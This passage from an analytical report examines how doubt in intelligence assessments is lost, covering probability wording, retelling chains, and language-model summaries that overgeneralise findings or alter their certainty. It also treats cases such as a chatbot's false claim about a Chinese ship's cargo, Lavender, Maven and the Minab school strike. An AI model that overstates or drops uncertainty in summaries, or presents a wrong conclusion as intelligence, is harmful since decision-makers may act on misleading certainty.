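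Every reader of the hostage scenario also saw a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. The deputy minister's briefing line has no such warning. All the estimates in the experiment came from people, so it cannot show how officials react when a model supplies the 65 per cent.

Having to give numbers made some people's estimates less accurate. The War College group also answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or the seven terms. Those who used percentages were about 14 per cent less accurate by their Brier scores, or 6 to 11 per cent less under other ways of converting words into numbers. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 points away from 50 per cent compared with 19 for the terms. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, and among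 the better half it was not reliable. A minister who reads "90 per cent" exactly as the analyst meant it can therefore still be too sure, because the analyst may have been too sure.

Officials' performance may be fairly easy to improve. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that they performed significantly better after two minutes of training.

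### What readers take a word to mean

Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that, in their written report, the chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected people to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant favourable odds.

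Official probability scales exist to prevent this, but they work only if readers understand the terms as the scales define them. People typically read "unlikely" as 16 per cent, which is outside both the American and British bands for that word. Their readings of "likely" and "very likely" fall inside the American bands. If that pattern holds for ministers, the scales fail mainly for events that are improbable but still worth preparing for. Suppose the deputy minister would evacuate the border villages at any risk above 25 per cent. If an analyst writes "unlikely" to mean 35 per cent and the deputy minister reads it as 16 per cent, she will not order the evacuation.

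One remedy is to base a scale of probability terms on what people already take each term to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) measured those meanings and built scales from them in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Readers understood these scales better than those of the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

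Visual codes for probability don't seem to work better than words. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, summarises a later test in which Dhami and colleagues compared the two. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to the verbal terms, but showed poor consistency with every format.

### Probability mixed up with confidence

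Adding a confidence rating to a probability gives readers something else they can misread. Suppose an analyst lowers her estimate from 80 to 70 per cent because her sources are thin, and reports low confidence for the same reason. A minister who sees the low confidence and lowers the 70 to 55 has counted the thin sources twice. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, warns that decision-makers may misinterpret how the two ratings relate.

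Guidance for analysts has not always helped. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025) separates probability from confidence, but in the United States a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) concluded that analysts had struggled to apply the 2015 directive on analytic standards because it never defined its confidence levels. Without a definition, "low confidence" could mean that the evidence is poor, that analysts disagree, or that new reports may substantially change the assessment.

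*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which each meaning of confidence, when spelled out, had its own effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. If a report leaves "low confidence" undefined, two ministers could therefore interpret it differently and reach different judgments.

Some analysts give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. In spring 2011, American officials' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range can always be condensed into a single, clearer figure.

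A single probability seems to be enough for a decision that cannot wait, but a minister who can wait also needs a sentence on what could change it, which a rating of "low confidence" does not supply. Suppose two forecasts both give a 60 per cent chance of an incursion. Tomorrow's satellite pass will move the first to either 90 or 30 per cent, with equal chances, while no new evidence is coming for the second. A minister who must decide tonight should treat the two forecasts alike. If she can wait a day, she should do so only in the first case, where she will learn something from the satellite pass.

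### Doubts passed from person to person

Participants in these experiments read a finished page, but several people have usually reworded a minister's page before she sees it. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how people reword information as they pass it on. In each of 15 sessions, one person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with a second person. The second person then discussed it with a third, and so on, in a chain of up to ten people.

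Most of the content disappeared. In the chain that the paper describes in detail, the opening conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three reached the end, all distorted. Losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about one item in five per retelling. Even at that lower rate, a caveat that passes through an analyst, a summary writer and an aide has about an even chance of arriving (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The researchers did not find that any category of information survived better than the others.

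The message's tone survived retelling much better than its facts. Statements about triclosan's dangers lasted longer than reassuring ones, and people who thought it more dangerous tended to pass on the warnings and leave out the reassurance. Listeners moved about 45 per cent of the way from their earlier view towards the tone of what they heard. In computer simulations of the same process, even a perfectly balanced message often became one-sided, usually in favour of the group's initial view. A balanced assessment might become one-sided in the same way in a ministry where most people already expect an attack.

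The conversations are only loosely comparable to those in government, because the participants were members of the public talking from memory, while an aide has the document on her desk and a superior who may check it. They are probably closest to an official briefing a minister in a corridor.

### Summaries by language models

A language model also has the document in front of it, and forgetting is not its problem. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts behind them. They counted an overgeneralisation when a summary turned a result about the patients studied into a claim about patients in general, moved a finding from the past tense to the present, or converted it into advice. These are the rates at which the newer models added such a claim when summarising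 100 medical abstracts:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models' summaries worse. Human specialists' summaries of 100 full-length articles, published in the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch, were not reliably broader than the originals, and the odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. But those specialists were writing for other experts, and a press officer or a hurried aide might have done no better than the models.

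Many of the changes look trivial, such as "did not result in" becoming "does not", but they might matter more in intelligence. If "the brigade moved fuel forward before its last two exercises" becomes "the brigade moves fuel forward before exercises", a report of two events turns into a general rule that somebody may use to predict the next exercise.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and a direct retest on 2026 models is hard to find. The nearest is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured certainty instead of breadth. Models rewrote single sentences, and another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical individual's did, though the people agreed only weakly with one another. The table shows the share of rewrites that changed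 the certainty, for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

| Model | Science as news: more certain | Science as news: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2025, but it now includes understating findings as well as inflating them. GPT-5.4 toned down scientific findings twice as often as it hardened them. Claude's earlier models did well in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but the newer one changed the certainty of more than half of the news rewrites, which suggests that keeping a claim narrow and keeping it tentative are separate skills.

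Radiology reports are probably the better guide to intelligence assessments, because both describe one particular case and use stock phrases for degrees of doubt. When smaller models rewrote whole reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 per cent of the sentences, though Belem and colleagues have not yet checked that measurement against human readers. Repeated paraphrasing is more worrying. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased single sentences from these reports, it had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five in succession. An intelligence service could paraphrase a text five times without planning to if each office that handles it runs it through its own software.

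Instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty, the share of altered news rewrites fell from 64 to 42 per cent, and upward and downward errors roughly balanced. That removes the bias on average, but any single summary a minister reads may still overstate or understate the certainty.

The evidence on randomness settings conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the models they tested overgeneralised less at the least random setting. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a study of repeated machine translation, also found that controlling the setting reduced distortion. But Belem and colleagues found that the least random setting made changes of certainty more common.

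### When every text sounds equally sure

Hedges can also disappear without the text becoming bolder overall. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 steps. At each step, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received a message and was instructed to share its important parts. One set of chains began with ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended near 4.4.

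The tentative texts had become firmer and the certain ones softer. If the same happened to intelligence reports, a minister would read about a wild rumour and a near-certainty in the same measured tone and be unable to tell them apart. An average measure of overconfidence could miss this because the two changes could offset each other.

Another set of chains began with a 195-word news article about library repairs. Only about a third of its 26 marked details survived, and hedges were among the first to disappear, typically within one step. However, only two of the details were hedges, and the instruction to pass on what is important partly justifies cutting them. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

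Summarization may remove some kinds of hedge more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compression removed mainly conversational hedges from summaries of Japanese YouTube videos, while formal hedges held steady or became slightly more common. An analyst who says "I'm honestly not sure about this one" in a recorded meeting should not rely on machine-written minutes to convey that doubt.

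### What a model knows and what its readers think it knows

When a language model writes the conclusion, readers have to infer from its prose how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own internal confidence. It measures calibration (whether answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time) and discrimination (whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones). People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse than the models on both.

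The researchers then chose explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, expressing doubt when that confidence was low. Both gaps shrank, although people's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the model's. Some of the readers' error had therefore come from the wording of the usual explanations, which did not convey information the model had about its own reliability.

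Better wording cannot convey more about an answer's reliability than the model can estimate. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and attaches "70 per cent" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help an analyst decide which answers to check. Another model with the same accuracy might be equally well calibrated but give 95 per cent to half its answers and 45 per cent to the rest, so the analyst could check the second group first. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that current models are too much like the first, because they can often estimate their average error rate but are much weaker at identifying which answers are wrong.

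Very little of this work has involved intelligence analysts. Dreslin and Baweja plan to interview analysts and show them model outputs that express uncertainty in different ways, but they had not yet carried out the study when they published its design in July 2025. They also review studies from other settings. Schaekermann and colleagues found that when an assistant highlighted cases likely to divide experts, its users reviewed more of those cases. Siegling found that people lost less trust after a system failed if it had disclosed its uncertainty beforehand. In interviews, analysts will describe what they think they would do, which may differ from what they actually do, as it did for the imagery analysts who counted cars with an AI assistant.

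### Which formats keep the doubt

A percentage with a plain warning about the evidence has worked best of the formats tested in experiments with national security professionals. It conveys the same odds to every reader, and it made officers at Air University want more information. Its main drawback is that analysts overstate their certainty when they have to choose a number, though training seems to reduce this.

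Percentages can be lost before they reach the reader. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article, fewer than a quarter of the percentages remained at the end of the chain. These were minor details such as poll results, and a headline probability might last longer, but a summariser could still drop or change it. The simplest protection is to keep the probability and the main reason for doubt in a fixed field that no person or model may reword.

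Other promising formats remain largely untested on decision-makers. These include the sentence "of every 12 lorries flagged, about 1 carries ammunition", explanations worded to match a model's confidence, and machine summaries of real assessments. The most useful missing experiment would give officials the same forecast in words or as a percentage, and attribute it to either an analyst or a model. If a percentage made officials more cautious when it came from an analyst but not when it came from a model, the old fear about false precision would be justified for machines. The experiment would need about 200 officials in each of the four groups, or about 800 in total, to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between those two effects. Friedman has already recruited more than twice that total.

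## What happened when machine outputs reached commanders and governments

Accounts of military errors involving machine outputs rarely contain evidence that anyone trusted a conclusion because a machine had produced it. In the most recent of the five cases in the table, the people who acted on the conclusion apparently did not know that a machine was involved. In two others, people disregarded correct information from a machine. The table briefly answers the same four questions about each case.

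| Case | What was the output? | Did recipients know a machine produced it? | What checking took place? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A claim that the ship carried nuclear weapons components | Apparently not until the last moment | A closer look just before the operation | US forces prepared to board, then stood down |
| VRYAN, a KGB computer model, early 1980s | A score for Soviet strength relative to American strength | Yes | Unknown | No attack; the effect on Soviet fears is disputed |
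| Lavender and the Gospel, Israeli targeting software, from 2023 | Suspected militants and buildings to strike | Yes | Disputed | Air strikes in Gaza |
| Maven Smart System, US targeting software, 2026 | Possible targets in Iran | Yes | No official findings published | About 13,500 US strikes, one of which apparently hit a school |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Data showing a climbing airliner | Yes | The crew misread the data | The ship shot down the airliner, killing 290 people |

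### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed summary of Lillis and Cohen's CNN story, the chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

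US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report. This happened "only just before the planned operation", according to CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The officials discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

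If the commanders did not know about the chatbot, their trust in the report cannot have been a label effect. The report came in the usual format from a command whose reports they were used to reading, and they seem to have trusted it as they would any other. It no longer showed how the cargo had been identified. A reader who knew that a chatbot had done it could have asked straight away whether anyone had compared its answer with the manifest.

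The analyst knew the conclusion came from a chatbot and may have trusted it too much. This is uncertain because CNN's account doesn't describe the analyst's reasoning or workload. Many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, so a human specialist could have made the same mistake, and the analyst might have passed on the specialist's conclusion unchecked too.

Disclosing the machine's role might have exposed the error sooner. The British officials in the Turing Institute's exercise asked for corroboration when they knew a classifier was involved. But their crisis was imaginary, and American officers who thought a nuclear shipment was about to reach port might have ordered the same preparations even if they had known how the report was produced.

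The preparations may have been reasonable. If a commander waits for a report to be checked before sending anyone, the ship may reach harbour first. It is better to start the check and the preparations together and allow the boarding only if the check confirms the report. Nobody has said publicly whether the US military had such a rule in this case. If it did, the safeguard worked, though slowly, but if an official just happened to take a second look, the United States avoided a confrontation with China partly by luck.

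The story depends on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, which had supplied the original intelligence, responded to its questions. The Jerusalem Post's retelling, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, misreports who discovered that AI had generated the report. It credits an analyst, but in CNN's text officials made the discovery, and the analyst had introduced the mistake when writing the report.

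It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. US officials said, according to The Jerusalem Post, that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models. In a standard report format, a conclusion from a well-tested government system would look the same as one from a free chatbot, unless the format had a field for naming the tool.

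### VRYAN and the Soviet war scare

Soviet leaders knew that one of their main measures of danger involved a computer. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the model to 1979.

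Most of what is publicly known about the VRYAN model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a top secret American review of how close the United States and the Soviet Union had come to war. The National Security Archive (2015), which collects declassified documents, obtained the review after a 12-year effort. The board describes VRYAN as a program meant to measure objectively the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, including politics and economics as well as weapons. The program was to warn the leadership if Soviet strength fell so far behind that a pre-emptive strike might be justified. The board concluded that the Soviets had been "highly dependent" on the model during the scare.

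VRYAN drew on more than 40,000 weighted elements. Averaging over that many elements reduces unrelated errors but not a bias they all share. Suppose all the elements count equally and each is typically 5 per cent too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error of the average is 5 divided by the square root of 40,000, or 0.025 per cent. If every element is 5 per cent too pessimistic because the officers who supply the data all lean the same way, the average is also 5 per cent too pessimistic, no matter how many more elements those officers add.

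People also had to choose the weights in VRYAN's score. In an invented example, American strength is always 100, and the Soviet Union scores 90 for its military and 40 for its economy. With equal weights, the Soviet total is 65. Giving the military three quarters of the weight raises the total to 77.5, while giving the economy that share lowers it to 52.5. If an alarm went off below 60, the choice of weights would determine whether the leadership received a warning. Calling such a score objective is mathwashing, although the people who chose VRYAN's weights may have believed in them.

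No one has published an account of how the KGB checked the model, and the information the model received from abroad was probably poor. The KGB had ordered its officers in Western capitals to look for signs of a coming attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues reported alarming signs they did not believe in, because Moscow had asked for them. If reports like these went into VRYAN, the number it gave Soviet leaders reflected their own fears.

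The Soviet Union did not attack, but the board thought the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive considers the board's review strong evidence that the scare was real, but notes that a 1984 CIA review had played down the danger and that historians still disagree.

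VRYAN's contribution is harder still to establish. The KGB built the model before the worst of the scare, so fear of an attack was probably a reason for creating it. The leadership also had other reasons to worry. Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982 and his successor, Yuri Andropov, in early 1984, and the board thought this turmoil had affected the control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also took two steps that did not depend on VRYAN. It introduced a special warning condition to alert its forces to a surprise attack, and its military intelligence was setting up a directorate to run agent networks abroad.

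The board's phrase "highly dependent" might describe false authority, but it is an American reconstruction of what Soviet leaders believed, and the board does not compare how they treated similar warnings from officers. The most useful records would be Politburo papers from months when VRYAN's score improved. If the leaders relaxed in those months, the model probably influenced them. If they ignored good scores and quoted bad ones, that was selective adherence, and an alarming memo might have served them equally well.

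### Lavender and the Gospel

The most direct testimony about trust in a machine concerns two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza. Lavender marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the Gospel recommended buildings to strike. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

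According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved it for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. Officers then often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. If the sample was representative, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000, though the army did not strike everyone on the list.

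One officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the machine "did it coldly". His reasoning resembles the machine heuristic, particularly the belief that a machine has no motives of its own. It is also the closest any of the five cases comes to a label effect, because he preferred the machine to a human being on the grounds that it was a machine. But he was one officer speaking months later, and he may have been explaining to himself why he had approved the strikes. His preference could even have been reasonable if grief was distorting soldiers' judgment badly enough.

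The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law and army rules. The two sides disagree partly over words, since a database that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants does much of what a prediction system does. They also disagree about whether analysts examined targets independently or gave them a 20-second look, and outsiders cannot tell how often each happened without the army's logs.

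Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote to a paper about West Point cadets, which sets the wider controversy aside, and the footnote cannot settle what happened in the operations rooms. But it raises the possibility that commanders understand that a system makes mistakes and decide to accept them, which reports of officers approving names in seconds can easily obscure.

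Both accounts could be true. An officer who knows that his superiors accept one wrong name in ten has little reason to study each name for an hour, so his hurry would be evidence of their policy more than of his faith in the software. Abraham's sources also said that the number of targets depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. When the army lowered it, they said, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

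Lowering the score at which people become targets can make an earlier accuracy figure misleading. Suppose that the 10,000 people with the highest scores include 9,500 militants, and that the next 10,000 include 8,000. An army that strikes only at the first group is right 95 per cent of the time and has 500 innocent people on its list. Adding the second group lowers its accuracy to 87.5 per cent and raises the number of innocent people to 2,500, five times as many, even though nobody trusts the machine more than before. Officers who still remember the 95 per cent figure from the first test would then overestimate the list's accuracy.

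Whether Lavender carried false authority therefore depends partly on when the army drew the sample it used to measure the error rate and how the threshold for listing someone changed afterwards. If commanders knew and accepted the error rate for the list they were using, their deference matched the system's accuracy, and the objection to their decision is moral and legal. If they relied on an old error rate after the threshold was loosened, they deferred too much. The machine's label may have been one reason for that, and pressure to produce targets quickly may have been another.

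### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used a targeting system on a still larger scale in its 2026 war with Iran. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepts. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans, according to Air Force Times. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

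Machine outputs appeal to commanders because they are fast. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war in Iran, an army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. During the war, information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes.

Little is known about how carefully those commanders checked Maven's recommendations, because the Pentagon has published no findings on it. The technology site The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A single team working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds to check each target, while 50 teams working in parallel would have had more than an hour. The number of reviewers therefore matters more than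 the number of targets, but it is not public.

The most closely examined strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. The Decoder estimates that about 120 children died, while Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* puts the total death toll at more than 160. On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target.

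Reporting so far mostly attributes the error to an old database entry. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the strike, describes a preliminary military finding that the error came from outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still listed the site as military. According to The Washington Post (2026), officials thought the building was an arms depot, and a person familiar with the strike recalled "some confusion" about why it was on the target list. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but added that Claude does not directly create targets. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude suggested 1,000 targets on the first day, unless "suggested" means that it picked out points of interest for people or other software to assess.

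Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains how a fixed military compound could have become a target without AI. US Central Command has compiled a list of such sites over decades, and military lawyers review it. Human reviewers would normally check a target again in the day or two before a strike. Former military leaders described the usual process to Semafor, so their accounts are weaker evidence of what happened on the first day of this war.

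Two later accounts describe warnings that did not stop the strike. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but others missed the note because the military's systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN story in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored these alerts for the sake of "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since the analyst's note concerned this site while the alerts concerned old information in general.

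According to CNN's sources, the software in the Minab case correctly warned that the information was old, and officials overruled it. If that is right, they trusted the software too little and put too much trust in a database entry that analysts had written and nobody had updated. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the reliance on outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a criticism that would apply equally if the targets had come from paper files.

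Maven could still have contributed indirectly. Software that lets an army strike more targets in a day leaves less time to check each one unless the army also adds reviewers. The Pentagon had instead been cutting people who might have done that checking. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme, launched in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. No one can separate the effect of ending it from the effect of faster targeting, because both changes came before the same war.

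Central Command has since tried to fix the problem partly with more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct an error in the military's main databases. The Pentagon stresses that humans decide on every strike. As of late September 2026, it had not published its investigation or formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

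More alerts may not help if officials ignored the earlier ones. Suppose the improved system flags 5 per cent of 13,500 targets as doubtful. Reviewers would have 675 alerts to examine, and if only ten concerned real errors, they would examine about 68 alerts on average to find each one. A tired reviewer might well start dismissing alerts after the first 50 false alarms. Blocking a strike until somebody has resolved the alert would protect civilians better than letting an officer close it with a click, but it would also slow the targeting that Maven is meant to speed up.

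### The USS Vincennes

The best-known case of people acting against a correct military computer is the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that distrusting a machine can be as harmful as trusting it too much. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and substituted a wrong judgment.

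The details make it less clearly a case of distrust. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the system's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or diving, operators had to compare successive altitude figures in a noisy room during a battle. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew members to distort the data without realising it.

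The ship's screens showed the correct output, but the crew misread it and told the captain the opposite. He acted largely on their reports, and may even have believed that he was following the instruments, since the men calling out the altitude were sitting in front of them. So the crew probably did not weigh the machine's conclusion and reject it because it came from a machine.

The Vincennes case shows that trusting a machine too little can also be dangerous. If the captain had ignored his crew's reports and looked at the altitude figures himself, 290 people might have lived. But the case does not show that officers should generally trust such systems more. Five years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had correctly dismissed a satellite system's warning of American missile launches as a false alarm.

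### What cases cannot show about frequency

Failures reach the public far more often than successes do. Suppose an intelligence service produces 10,000 AI-assisted reports in a year and 1 per cent are seriously wrong. Suppose also that journalists learn of one in ten of the 100 bad reports, because bad reports cause trouble and people leak them, but only one in 10,000 of the 9,900 sound ones. The public then hears of ten bad reports and one sound one, so about 91 per cent of the known reports are wrong, although only 1 per cent of all reports are. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, the known cases would look almost the same, with 50 bad reports and one sound one.

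Secrecy can also distort the picture in the other direction, by hiding failures. If no one had talked to CNN, the Chinese ship would be missing from every list of AI errors. Inquiries rarely examine an official who defers to a worthless model and happens to be right, though the deference was just as unwarranted as it would have been in a disaster. A machine's output can also feature prominently in the story of a decision the government had already made, without having influenced anyone.

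The figure of 13,500 strikes is the closest thing to a denominator in these cases, but it is a poor one. Nobody has published how many other strikes hit the wrong target, so the one strike on a school, about 0.007 per cent of the total, does not give an error rate. The figure also counts every strike that Maven supported, whether or not Maven proposed the target. To measure false authority, researchers would need to know how often Maven was wrong, how often people followed it when it was wrong, and how often they followed equally wrong advice from analysts. The West Point experiment measured both kinds of deference for pictures of aircraft, but nobody has published such figures for real targets.

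A single well-documented case can still show that a chatbot's error can reach officers preparing to board a foreign ship, which is reason enough to require intelligence reports to name the tools used to produce them. Good documentation can also help correct a mistaken theory about what caused a case. Minab involved an outdated entry that human officials had approved, though it looked at first like blind trust in AI. A law that only required human approval of AI-selected targets would have done little about that entry.

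An intelligence service could estimate how often AI-assisted reports contain serious errors by reviewing a random sample instead of waiting for disasters. If reviewers found no serious errors in 300 such reports, the service could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent. To compare AI-assisted reports with ordinary ones, the service would need about 2,300 of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1 and 2 per cent. The reviewers should not know which reports involved AI, because knowing could affect how hard they look for mistakes.

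## Machine outputs used to justify decisions already taken

The best-documented case of after-the-fact justification comes from US immigration detention, where officials rewrote a risk tool to fit a policy they had already adopted. The records of this change are good, but the evidence that the tool then convinced anyone is much weaker.

### Four tests

Suppose the deputy minister's government mobilises its army and then publishes the model's 70 per cent forecast as the reason. A critic who calls this after-the-fact justification has to show that the forecast did not cause the order and could not have stopped it. Four kinds of evidence can help show this, though each can mislead.

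Comparing dates is the simplest way to check whether a forecast led to a decision. If the cabinet ordered the mobilisation on Monday and asked for the forecast on Wednesday, the forecast did not cause the order. It could still have led to a reversal if ministers would have backed down on seeing a figure as low as 10 per cent, and checking a decision after making it is sensible. Recorded dates can also make a forecast appear to have informed a decision when ministers may have made up their minds weeks before anyone wrote anything down.

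Another sign that the decision came first is that officials altered the model until its output supported the decision. Engineers often have good reasons to alter a model. They should adjust it if, for example, incursions followed half of the forecasts that put the chance at 20 per cent, but not simply because the cabinet disliked the forecasts. Even without altering the model, officials can get the answer they want by running it with different settings. If each run has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving that answer, the chance that at least one of ten runs does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

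Officials may also have ignored outputs that contradicted their position. A minister who publishes this month's estimate of 70 per cent may not have disclosed last month's estimate of 20 per cent. But selective adherence, in which officials follow outputs that match what they already believe, produces the same pattern, and in that case the output may still have some effect on the decision.

The test closest to the definition is whether any possible output would have changed the decision. For a single mobilisation, nobody can know unless ministers wrote down beforehand which forecast would stop them. When officials make the same kind of decision thousands of times, a researcher can estimate the answer:

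influence = share of cases in which officials act when the output favours acting − share in which they act when it does not

If border officers detain 90 per cent of the travellers whom software flags and 90 per cent of those it clears, the flags have no visible influence. A large difference between the two rates is harder to interpret, because the officers and the software may be responding separately to the same facts, such as a conviction for smuggling. A difference near zero is therefore better evidence that the flags do not influence officers than a large difference is that they do.

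Whether a score came before or after the decision also depends on which decision a critic means. A score can come before the decision to detain a particular traveller but after the decision to detain nearly all travellers like him.

### A detention tool that lost the option of release

The law requires US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to detain some of the people it arrests for deportation while their cases are pending. ICE can release others, with or without a bond, money they forfeit if they fail to appear in court. From 2012 ICE used an automated tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to recommend whether to detain or release each person. Reformers hoped it would reduce detention.

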